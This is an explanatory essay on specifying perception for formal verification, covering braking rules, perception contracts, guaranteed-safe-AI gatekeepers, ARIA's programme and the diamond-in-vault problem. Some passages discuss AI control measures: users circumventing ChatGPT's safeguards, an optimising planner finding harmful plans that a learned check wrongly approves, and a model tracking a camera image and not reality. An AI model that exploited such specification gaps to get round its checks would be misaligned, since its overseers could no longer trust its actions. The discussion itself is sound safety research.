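Logic also requires a statement to have a single truth value for each picture. A model that generates words partly at random may mention the tail on one run and omit it on the next. Users can turn off the randomness, but the description may still omit something the model can detect. One model in the study identified size as relevant but often left it out of its descriptions. Another produced descriptions in the wrong format for about 13% of the pictures in one test.

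### Where the models misread pictures

Spatial relations are a common weakness. Mavridou and colleagues say vision-language models still struggle with complex ones, and Wüst and colleagues' programs can't express relations between particular objects. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, tested three small openly available models, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, which scored between 66% and 74% on questions about depth and distance. Another test, MMVP, uses pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as similar although people see a clear difference. The models got both pictures right in only 35% to 43% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

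Training on 10,000 artificial pictures about such skills raised the best score on pairs to 57%, which suggests that a lack of suitable examples is part of the problem. Larger models may already do much better.

The formula for cats required the ears to be on the head, but Con_spec can't express that requirement. Its concepts apply to the picture as a whole, so a rule about ears and fur can't distinguish a cat from a man carrying a fur coat.

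Errors also add up when a rule compares many words. For a truck, hasCon(wheels) requires "wheels" to score higher than each of 12 irrelevant concepts. If each comparison holds for 95% of truck pictures, hasCon(wheels) could be true for as few as 40% of them. It would be true for 54% if the failures were independent, and for more if they tended to occur in the same pictures. A rule of the form "if hasCon(wheels), then..." requires nothing of the classifier on pictures where hasCon(wheels) is false.

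A more reliable model would reduce these errors, but it would probably be larger, and no verifier could analyze a model with billions of parameters over a region of pixel space. Con_spec got its quick proofs by replacing CLIP's image encoder with a linear map, but it therefore measures "ears" using the tested classifier's own representation of the image. Elboher and colleagues can use any detector because it runs once on each photograph, before the proof begins, and a person checks what it found.

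## Can the requirement be placed on the whole system instead?

Every substitute so far is an attempt to state which answer a network should give for a picture. A carmaker may not need such a statement, because what it needs is a car that doesn't hit anyone, and people can define a collision in metres. Seshia and colleagues suggest in their 2017 essay that when a problem is too hard, "perhaps we should change the problem". They would specify the behaviour of the whole system and give the perception network inside it no specification of its own, which they expect to be easier in most cases. The study of the taxiing aircraft used this approach to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

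### The braking rule

Their example is an automatic emergency braking system that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia had used to test their methods in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). A camera films the road, a neural network detects objects in the pictures, and a controller brakes when something is too close. According to *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), the controller relies on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

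Seshia and colleagues write the requirement in *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always" and "until":

G [AV moving → dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at every moment", x_AV is the position of the autonomous vehicle, x_env is the position of an object near it, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula means that whenever the car is moving, it is more than Δ away from every object. Seshia (2021) points out in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* that the formula doesn't include the network's inputs or outputs.

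The rule is only a partial specification, since a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it. The car also can't ensure compliance alone, because another driver may run into it from behind. And someone has to decide that rain and the road surface don't count as objects. Still, these matters are much easier to settle than what a pedestrian looks like.

### What the rule requires of the network

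The developers of the perception network can't do much with the formula until someone works out what it means for them. Suppose that the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary object, and that Δ is 1 metre. The distance it needs has four parts:

- Braking at 8 m/s² takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
- If 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes act, the car covers another 2 metres.
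- If the network may report an object as up to 2 metres further away than it is, the controller must allow 2 metres for that.
- The car must stop 1 metre short.

The total is 30 metres, so the controller must brake as soon as the reported distance falls to 30. The network must report every object within 30 metres and never overestimate its distance by more than 2 metres. An object at 28 metres may then be reported at 30, which leaves just enough distance to stop.

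This requirement doesn't mention any categories. If the network labels a cat as a fox or a litter bin as a pedestrian, the car will still stop. People can also dispute the numbers. For example, on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the total becomes 55 metres.

The requirement concerns only missed objects. A network that reports an obstacle 5 metres ahead in every picture would meet the requirement, but the car would never move. A usable specification needs a second requirement that limits false alarms on an empty road.

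A verifier can't use either requirement yet, because "an object within 30 metres" describes the road, not the picture. Proving that a camera network meets the requirement still takes a formula for which pictures show such an object, so the grounding problem remains. Testing becomes easier, however, because a laser scanner on a test car can measure the true distance for every picture the camera takes, so nobody has to label millions of pictures by hand.

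In their 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues describe the constraints they derive from a system's requirement as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network. Dreossi and colleagues search in this way. They replace the network with a much simpler function and analyse the whole system to find situations in which a perception error would matter, then look for pictures of those situations that the real network gets wrong. Seshia shows two mistakes that the search found in Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. One was of no concern and the other was a real hazard, a difference that a list of the network's errors alone would not have shown.

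The search can find failures but can't show that none are left. Writing a requirement for the whole system also leaves open what anyone can assert about the learned model inside it, a question that *Trustworthy AI* (2020) raises.

### From "pedestrian" to "obstacle"

The requirement in the braking example avoids categories by being stricter than necessary. A car that must not hit pedestrians doesn't have to stop for litter bins, but one that stops for every obstacle also stops for pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki recommend this as a general method, which they call strengthening a requirement. They consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" impossible to specify completely, for the same reasons their formula for pedestrians failed. They say engineers could precisely specify the stronger requirement, "detect obstacles within 10 meters", and meet it with ordinary programming, using laser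 scanners, radar and signal processing.

They would also split a component that detects both obstacles and pedestrians, so that programmers write the obstacle detector and only the pedestrian detector learns from examples. Similarly, when a learned detector draws a box around each object and names it, perhaps only the box matters for safety. If so, engineers can develop the naming part less rigorously.

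Some requirements about cats can be placed on the whole system. The maker of the robot lawnmower mentioned earlier could require it to stop for anything firmer than grass, which includes a cat's tail. Changing the sensor can also help. Some cat flaps read the identity chip under a cat's skin and open only for a chip number that the owner has stored. The requirement is then about a number, so the flap keeps out foxes without a definition of a fox.

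Strengthening fails when the right action depends on the category. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles. To choose between them, it has to identify which one is a pedestrian. A more common problem is a plastic bag blowing across a motorway. A car that brakes hard for it may be hit by the car behind, so "stop for every object" is not always the cautious choice.

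Categories also help to predict where things will go. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) discusses the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, involving an Uber test vehicle. Several of the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path. Without categories, the obstacle requirement above, which assumes a stationary object, would have to allow for the fastest movement of anything that might be there. A pedestrian moving at 2 m/s can step from the kerb into the lane within a second. A car that allowed for the same movement from every post and parked bicycle would have to drive very slowly through any town.

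Where categories can't be avoided, engineers can still calculate how reliable the detector has to be. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that takes the safety requirement for a vehicle and the known behaviour of its controller, and computes what the object detector must achieve. In its example, a car has to respond correctly to a crossing that may hold a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The controller's part of the calculation uses the detector's accuracy on each category to give a lower limit on the probability that the car behaves safely. The result is a requirement such as "recognise at least this share of pedestrians". The required share is precise, but someone still has to measure the detector's performance on pictures that people have labelled.

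### How wrong may perception be?

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois have developed the idea of the 30-metre requirement into a general method. A *perception contract* states how wrong perception may be, in each situation, while the system stays safe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that takes the true state x of the system, such as a car's position and speed, and returns a set of permitted estimates. If h(x, e) is what the perception software reports in state x and environment e (the light or the weather, for example), the contract must meet two conditions:

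- *conformance*: for every x and e in the stated range, h(x, e) is in M(x);
- *correctness*: the system stays safe whenever perception returns values from M(x), whichever values these are.

In the braking example, M contains every reported distance that is at most 2 metres more than the true one. The sum that came to 30 metres establishes correctness. Conformance is the claim that the network never overstates the distance by more than 2 metres.

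Making one condition easier to meet makes the other harder. The network can easily meet a contract that permits huge errors, but the car will crash. If the contract permits almost no errors, the car is safe as long as the network meets it, but the network won't.

Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands using a camera. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres up, at 10 metres per second. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in each picture, and a standard geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. Li and colleagues represent the environment with two numbers, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

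Their program samples positions and lighting conditions, runs the real perception software on simulated pictures, and fits a contract to the errors. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if perception returned any estimate the contract permits. If the aircraft could leave the boxes, the program removes the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and tries again. The verifier only has to handle the contract and the equations of motion, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Li and colleagues say the perception software in their studies is far beyond what network verifiers can handle.

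After 12 rounds, the program had found a set of lighting conditions under which it could prove the landing safe, provided that perception satisfies the contract. It excluded very dim and very bright light, where perception failed, and also nearly normal light with the sun at certain angles, because glare hid the points on the runway. Some dim conditions were acceptable because the sun compensated for the low light. Of ten simulated landings under excluded conditions, eight left the boxes.

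However, conformance is measured, not proved. Li and colleagues wanted 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of estimates keep to the contract. They drew 40,000 samples and 92.4% kept to it, but the proof requires every estimate to do so.

They also simulated 30 landings under the approved conditions, and all 30 stayed inside the boxes. Of about 30,000 estimates made during these landings, 29,590 satisfied the contract, so an average of about 14 per landing violated it. The aircraft probably landed safely anyway because a single bad estimate has little effect before the next one corrects it. But the proof doesn't apply to a landing with even one violation, so the evidence that these landings are safe comes mostly from the 30 simulations. Thirty successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

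Li and colleagues add that the measured conformance holds only while the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions as the samples. Their samples varied two features of the light, so a runway with fresh tyre marks or standing water might produce errors that the contract doesn't allow.

### Using a contract on the road

A moving car can't check whether its perception satisfies a contract, because M starts from the true state, which the car can't access. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) train a network to work in the opposite direction, from perception's output to a set of true states that could have produced it. The car then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the real one. If perception outputs a distance of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 22, the car behaves as if it were 14.

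They tested this in a driving simulator on a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true distances, the car was safe in all 54. With two widely used networks, YOLO for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies, but in the 45 with fog and rain it hit the car in front or left its lane.

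The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, and the journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues prove that the method always works if the set always contains the true state. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the set sometimes did not contain it. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data has this problem.

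Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tried a similar method on a quadcopter. The quadcopter landed safely on its pad when it used the learned set of possible errors, but not without it.

These results support the idea that a system can tolerate a good deal of perception error if its designers know how large the error may be.

### Rules about what the detector reports

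Some requirements apply to the perception system but don't define which class is correct for an object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example of requiring a detector to assign a class to each new object within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears. In one sequence from KITTI, a standard collection of driving videos, a detector classified an object as a cyclist for two frames and as a pedestrian in the third. The change shows that the detector made an error, even if we don't know which class was correct.

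Researchers have designed temporal logics for such rules. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, can refer to each detected object, its class, the detector's confidence and the time. It can express the rule about keeping to one class, but it can't describe where objects are. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) can. For example, an STPL formula can require that objects don't jump across the picture between frames, or that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one point from the laser scanner.

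Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a program that checks rules of this kind while a car drives. One of them is, for every object o in the current frame:

if P(o) > 0.8 and o is well inside the picture, then o was in the previous frame with P(o) > 0.7,

where P(o) is the detector's confidence. Another requires the box around an object to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, each check took less than a thousandth of a second.

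The rules are easy to check because they take the detector's labels as given. "The class of o is cyclist" is a basic statement in these logics, true if the detector reported "cyclist". A detector that labels every cat a fox in every frame therefore passes, as does one that never reports anything. A correct detector can also fail when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because the pedestrian appears in the middle of the picture without having been in the previous frame.

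The same rules can check human-made labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the official labels of public driving datasets as if they came from a detector, and found inconsistencies. Since developers train and test detectors on such labels, checking them may be one of the more useful applications.

### Proving a car safe if its sensors are right

The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues that engineers could combine proofs and measurements to make a whole car provably safe. It makes no claim about AI safety in general. The proposal has three layers:

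- The car's basic software runs on a small operating system that programmers have already proved free of certain faults.
- The car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. If it obeys them, its sensors are correct and everyone else follows the law, it provably won't cause an accident.
- Engineers estimate how often the sensors fail, using the methods they already use for other hardware.

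A neural network may still drive, but a simple program, which engineers have proved correct, checks each command and blocks any that would break the rules. The network itself then needs no specification, because the program limits what it can do.

RSS also fixes a fault in the braking rule, which requires that nothing ever come within Δ of the car. No car can guarantee that, so RSS requires only that the car not cause a collision.

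The weak point is the condition that the sensors are correct. The checking program relies on perception for facts such as the distance to the next vehicle. If that distance comes from radar or a laser scanner, the proposal is reasonable, since the physics of those instruments is well understood. But traffic rules also depend on stop signs, red lights and crossings, which a car can't identify with radar. One of the essay's assumptions is that no pedestrian jumps out in front of the car except at a crossing, so the system needs the locations of the crossings.

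The essay treats estimating sensor reliability as solved, apart from deliberate attacks. That is largely true for hardware, because faults tend to occur at random and a second sensor can take over. Networks fail differently. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses were random, it would miss the same pedestrian in five successive frames only once in 100,000 cases. If it instead misses the one pedestrian in ten who wears something unusual, it will miss that person in all five frames, and a second network with similar training may do the same.

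Simulations by Miao and colleagues give some idea of how much depends on this condition. Their cars used the RSS formula for emergency braking, yet most scenarios became unsafe once real networks supplied the distances. Some failures were lane departures, which a braking formula can't prevent, and the researchers deliberately chose harsh weather. But the driving rules were the same as in the safe runs with perfect perception.

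### Tasks with no system around them

A requirement on the whole system helps when people can describe the harm in measurable quantities, such as distance, speed or force. It helps less when one network turns pictures directly into steering commands, as in an experimental Nvidia car that Seshia and colleagues mention. The braking rule still applies to that car, but the network never outputs a distance, so a perception contract has nothing to limit.

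For other tasks, the network is the entire system, as in Seshia and colleagues' example of a network that reads loan applications and returns a decision. There is no surrounding system that could supply a requirement, so any specification has to be about the decisions themselves. People can at least write partial specifications for loans, such as that a higher income must never turn an approval into a refusal, because income is already a number.

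When a system's job is to identify cats, a requirement on the whole system still has to mention cats. A camera that counts strays must produce a total close to the real number of cats. In a photo album, the label is the product. If someone searches for "cat" and gets a picture of a fox, the only error is that the picture doesn't show a cat, and there is no physical failure, such as a car crash or an aircraft leaving the runway, that the requirement could mention instead.

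## What follows for proposals to prove AI systems safe?

Some researchers want to use formal proof on AI systems far more capable than an image classifier, including ones that could run laboratories or manage power grids. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an influential version of this idea. Several of its 17 authors know first-hand how hard it is to specify perception, including Seshia; Clark Barrett, who helped build the verifier for the aircraft networks; and Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples.

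Some proponents of proving AI systems safe argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They want AI safety to improve as bridge building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

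### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A *guaranteed safe* AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

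The world model is the main addition to ordinary network verification, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate them to outcomes. If W(s, a) is the set of outcomes that the world model allows when the AI takes action a in situation s, the claim to prove is

for every situation s and every outcome o in W(s, f(s)), Safe(o).

The guarantee can also be a limit on probability, such as "the chance of an unsafe outcome is below one in a million".

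The verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect, so nobody has to analyse the AI's own parameters. If a robot's controller outputs a path for the arm, the verifier only has to check that path. Supporters call this kind of verifier a *gatekeeper*, and it works much like the small program that blocks dangerous commands in the self-driving proposal.

### Where "person" and "harm" come in

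Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They acknowledge that "cause" and "harm" are hard to define formally, though theoretical proposals exist. The word "human" also needs a formal definition.

A world model can keep a list of the people in a room and their positions, which makes "The robot's arm stays at least 50 centimetres from every person" a statement about distances. But the robot detects people through a camera, so the world model also has to describe which pictures the camera might take when a person is there. That brings back the problem of simulators and image generators. If the model assumes that the list is complete, the proof doesn't cover a child whom the camera missed.

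"Harm" is harder to specify, because no sensor measures it. Whether a chatbot's advice harms the person who follows it can depend on almost any fact about that person. Dalrymple and colleagues also call harm a vague predicate, since people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts.

They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each kind would provide "if successfully implemented". Four of the levels matter most here:

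| Level | Specification | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | People write rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The aircraft rules |
| 4 | The top level is logic, but neural networks stand for certain human concepts | The stop-sign rule with a specification network |
| 5 | An AI writes the specification from parts that people have all audited | None for a perceptual concept |
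| 7 | The specification covers everything that people might want, in every context | None |

Level 4 ranks above the aircraft rules only because of the words "if successfully implemented". For a rule about people, successful implementation would include a network that recognises people correctly. Nobody can prove that a network does this, just as nobody can prove that one recognises stop signs correctly. People can't audit a network as a definition of "person", so moving to level 5 would require a definition they can audit.

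Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of learned specifications in their discussion of reward functions, which score outcomes and are often learned from human choices. They say that a learned reward function is usually impossible to interpret, and that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, would fail to single out the right function. Quine's linguist similarly could not single out the meaning of "gavagai" by collecting more evidence.

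A capable AI also makes small errors in a specification more serious. Suppose that a learned check wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If plans arrive more or less at random, the check will rarely make this mistake. But a planner that searches ten million harmful plans for one that passes will find about ten. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore say that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system is good at optimising. Adversarial examples show that a search can easily find a network's mistakes.

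They suggest two ways to avoid the difficult concepts. One is to use a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, like the inner set of clear cases for "cat". The other is to place the requirement on the whole system, as with the braking rule.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the best-known objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a library for testing software, and likes formal verification, but thinks some papers claim too much for it. He says trouble arises from the gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program that implements it, and between the program and reality. He says of the plan to prove safety relative to a world model that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the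 world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Other critics similarly argue that proofs apply to symbols, which describe the physical world only approximately. For example, engineers used formal methods to exclude certain faults in the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proofs didn't cover the physical descent or rule out a defective transistor. People who assess safety evidence already take this limit into account. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the factors that determine how good a proof is as evidence.

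Supporters reply that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model of a braking car can allow any deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s² instead of predicting how well the tyres will grip. A proof that covers the whole range then holds on both wet and dry roads. Supporters call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it includes everything that can happen, along with some things that can't. They would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller when observations don't fit the model.

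This is a good answer for braking, because engineers can measure deceleration on many surfaces and know which conditions make it worse. For perception, the overapproximation would have to include every picture a camera might take of a person. No one can confirm that a set of pictures does so, as the work with image generators showed. A set that is certain to include them all, such as the whole of pixel space, also includes every picture of an empty room, so a robot that relied on it could never conclude that a room was empty.

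Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect how likely the model is to be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property that the verifier has proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose that a robot's perception has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the model's assumptions on each frame. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 108,000 frames, so the formula guarantees only about a 90% chance of a safe hour. The true chance of a safe hour may be much higher, because most bad frames do no damage. But somebody would have to show that and also measure the one-in-a-million rate.

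Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. They are right, and this openness is an advantage when people can evaluate the assumptions. People can inspect the assumption that "deceleration is at least 4 m/s²" in a way that they can't inspect "this network recognises people", even if both are stated openly.

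They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. Even if that is right, people may not be able to read the AI's model, and a specification about people or harm would require a model they can read.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small modern model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Supporters mostly agree, but answer that the gatekeeper checks the proposed action instead of the model's parameters. That answer works as long as the specification and world model don't contain a large network. If the gatekeeper relied on a leading vision-language model to decide what counts as a person, its designers would have to verify that model's behaviour or trust it without proof.

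### Passwords, fences and DNA

Both sides discuss the example of machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, suggested in 2023 that such machines should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters answer that the machine would only have to compare each requested sequence with a list that a biosafety board had approved.

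The two versions need very different specifications. If L is the approved list, the narrow version is

for every requested sequence q, if q is not in L, then the machine does not make q.

A program can check this letter by letter without a definition of harm. The board's experts decide what is safe, and the proof shows only that the machine follows their decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similarly narrow example, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. But another of their examples requires a system to reject any sequence that could be used to make substances harmful to human health. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that requirement, and the reply about lists doesn't answer it.

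Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow properties that they consider within reach:

- a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials;
- AI chips that work only inside a permitted area, which they call geofencing;
- chips that stop working after a set time, or that someone can switch off remotely;
- sensors that erase their private keys if anyone tampers with them.

None of these needs a perceptual concept. A password is a string of characters, and a location is a pair of coordinates. The proofs still depend on physical assumptions, since a false satellite signal could make a chip appear to be inside the fence, but engineers can describe and test such attacks. The difficulty returns if the designer switches to a sensor such as a camera for face login. The computer must then tell whether a picture shows its owner, so the specification needs a formula for that person's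 face.

The reply about narrow properties therefore works only for narrow properties. Critics complain that supporters cite simple, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it matters. The complaint seems fair for some examples in the 2024 proposal, such as a household robot that must ensure that "no harm comes to humans" and a system that diagnoses diseases. Some supporters now say that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

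Supporters can still argue that many narrow proofs are important in combination. If neither humans nor AIs can break into power stations and water systems, a misbehaving AI can do less damage, whatever its goals. This argument supports securing infrastructure, and it would hold even if nobody ever managed to specify "harm".

### The programme since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that leading AI systems could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

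The plan has changed considerably. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that parts of critical infrastructure now make over the internet.

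Nora Ammann later took over as director and Dalrymple became a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, published there, moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

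Neither change was a response to the difficulty of specifying perception. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the poorer prospects for agreement. Dalrymple is also concerned about time. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian that the science needed to assume that advanced systems are reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to control and reduce the damage.

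Still, the new focus suits what people can specify. There is good evidence that formal proof works in cybersecurity. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. AI may now reduce the labour of proof. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove some security properties of the Signal messaging protocol, concerning keys and messages. Earlier work by Signal's developers had made the analysis faster. When the researchers tried older versions with known faults, the proof failed, as it should.

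Better proof tools won't supply the specification, however. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to rely mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so they will need to understand and audit them. The programme is funding tools that would help by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An auditor can read a firewall rule and think about what it omits, but can't do the same with a neural network that stands for "person". The tools could usefully show the auditor surprising pictures, but the pictures not shown would remain unchecked. Ammann lists robots that work around people as a possible later application, so the programme may eventually face this problem.

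### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no one can ever specify harm completely, whatever tools they have. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If O is the true answer to the question "is this harmful?", its *entropy*, H(O), is the uncertainty about O before anyone consults the specification. A yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(O; R) is the amount by which learning the specification's verdict R reduces that uncertainty. (Young writes I for the specification as well.) The theorem is that, when harm is defined outside the specification,

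I(O; R) < H(O).

The specification would always leave some uncertainty about harm. Young argues in a proof sketch that O contains information the specification lacks, because O is external to it. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts this, so the inequality must be strict.

Whether this proves anything depends on a standard identity:

I(O; R) = H(O) − H(O | R),

where H(O | R) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification's verdict is known. Mutual information is therefore less than H(O) exactly when H(O | R) is greater than zero, which means exactly when the specification leaves harm uncertain. But "O contains information that the specification lacks" already says that H(O | R) is greater than zero. The premise is the conclusion in other words.

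The premise can be false even for something external to the specification. Suppose a factory counts a room as dangerous if the temperature is above 40°C, and a specification contains the same rule and receives an accurate reading. The temperature is outside the specification, but the rule always gives the right answer, so H(O | R) is zero and the two sides of Young's inequality are equal. The same is true of a settled list of all cat images.

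Young's comparison with maps has a similar gap. A map can't contain everything about a territory, but a map that shows only which side of a border each town is on can be completely accurate.

Young also makes an argument about ambiguous words, defining *semantic entropy* as the uncertainty about which meaning of a word someone intends. If half of people use "harm" to mean only physical injury, and the other half include distress, the semantic entropy is 1 bit. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee agreement with the true answer when semantic entropy is above zero. In support, Young infers that H(O) is then above zero too, and that mutual information must therefore be less than H(O). The second step doesn't follow, because a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an accurate record of the toss shares that full bit of information with it.

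If two people disagree about whether distress is harm, no single verdict on a distressing act can match both views. This is another case of the problem of blurred boundaries, and the same remedies apply. Waismann's open texture is a better reason than entropy to doubt that any list of harms is final.

Young also proposes I(O; R)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where a higher ratio means a better-aligned system. The measure can rank specifications in the wrong order. Suppose that half of all possible actions are harmful, and compare two specifications:

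| Specification | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | I(O; R)/H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Accurate | 5% | 5% | 0.71 |

The cautious specification never allows a harmful action, yet it gets less than half the score because the measure penalises forbidding harmless actions as well as allowing harmful ones. A partial specification that forbids too much may be enough to guarantee safety, so such a guarantee could exist even if complete specification is impossible.

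### Finding a diamond in a learned model

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, face a version of the grounding problem. They often use diamonds as the example, because a diamond is much easier to define than harm or a cat. It consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a regular lattice. Suppose someone wants an AI to keep a diamond in a vault. If the AI's world model is a list of atoms and their positions, the specification is easy to write.

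A learned world model is unlikely to contain such a list. It consists of whatever internal numbers helped it predict its observations, and nobody chose those numbers to stand for atoms. Whoever writes the specification has to find out which combination of them means "the diamond is in the vault", and has to do so again if the system replaces its model with a better one, perhaps based on different physics.

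A model with two internal numbers is enough to show the difficulty. Let d be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, and let c be 1 if the camera's picture shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The learned model doesn't store d and c separately. It stores

u = d + c and v = d − c.

In all the examples that people can label, the camera is working, so d = c and v = 0. Two formulas then fit every label perfectly:

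- (u + v)/2, which equals d, so it tracks the diamond;
- (u − v)/2, which equals c, so it tracks the picture.

If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, d is 0 and c is 1, so the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. A verifier's proof that the AI's plan keeps the second formula at 1 could therefore be correct even when the vault is empty.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used a vault like this in a 2021 report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. More labels of the usual kind don't help, because people label what they see, and the two formulas differ only when what people see is misleading. Being a cat differs from looking like one in the same way, but here specifying only the appearance doesn't avoid the problem, because the owner of the vault wants the diamond itself.

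The 2024 proposal has the same difficulty. Level 4 on its scale uses networks to connect human concepts to "real physical states", so each network has to track the diamond instead of the picture. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring an AI never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, so that no one has to model every consequence. But they say this needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system. Finding the right formula in u and v is a tiny example of that task. They prefer world models that people can inspect, which would help a great deal because engineers who choose the variables themselves can make "diamond" one of them. The engineers would still need a reliable way to set its value from the camera.

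### The cost of asking for judgements

Christiano has discussed several techniques for preventing an AI from failing badly on even a single input, including training it on inputs that another program has chosen to make it fail, studying its inner workings, and formal verification. For verification, a learned judge could replace the hand-written specification, so perhaps no one would need to write down a definition of "harmful". The judge might be slower and more capable than the system it assesses, since it could take more time over each decision.

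One objection is that most verification techniques assume they can check the specification quickly and as often as needed. A computer can evaluate an inequality such as "the distance is more than 1 metre" almost instantly, but a person may need several seconds to judge a picture. At five seconds each, one person would need about 89 million years to judge the 563 trillion possible pictures in the toy camera study.

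Sampling takes less work but gives a weaker result. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one input in a billion takes about three billion judgements, by the same arithmetic as for stop signs. One person working without a break would need about 475 years to make them. A network that made each judgement in a hundredth of a second would finish in about a year on one processor, or in a day on 350, but people would still have to establish how often the network is right.

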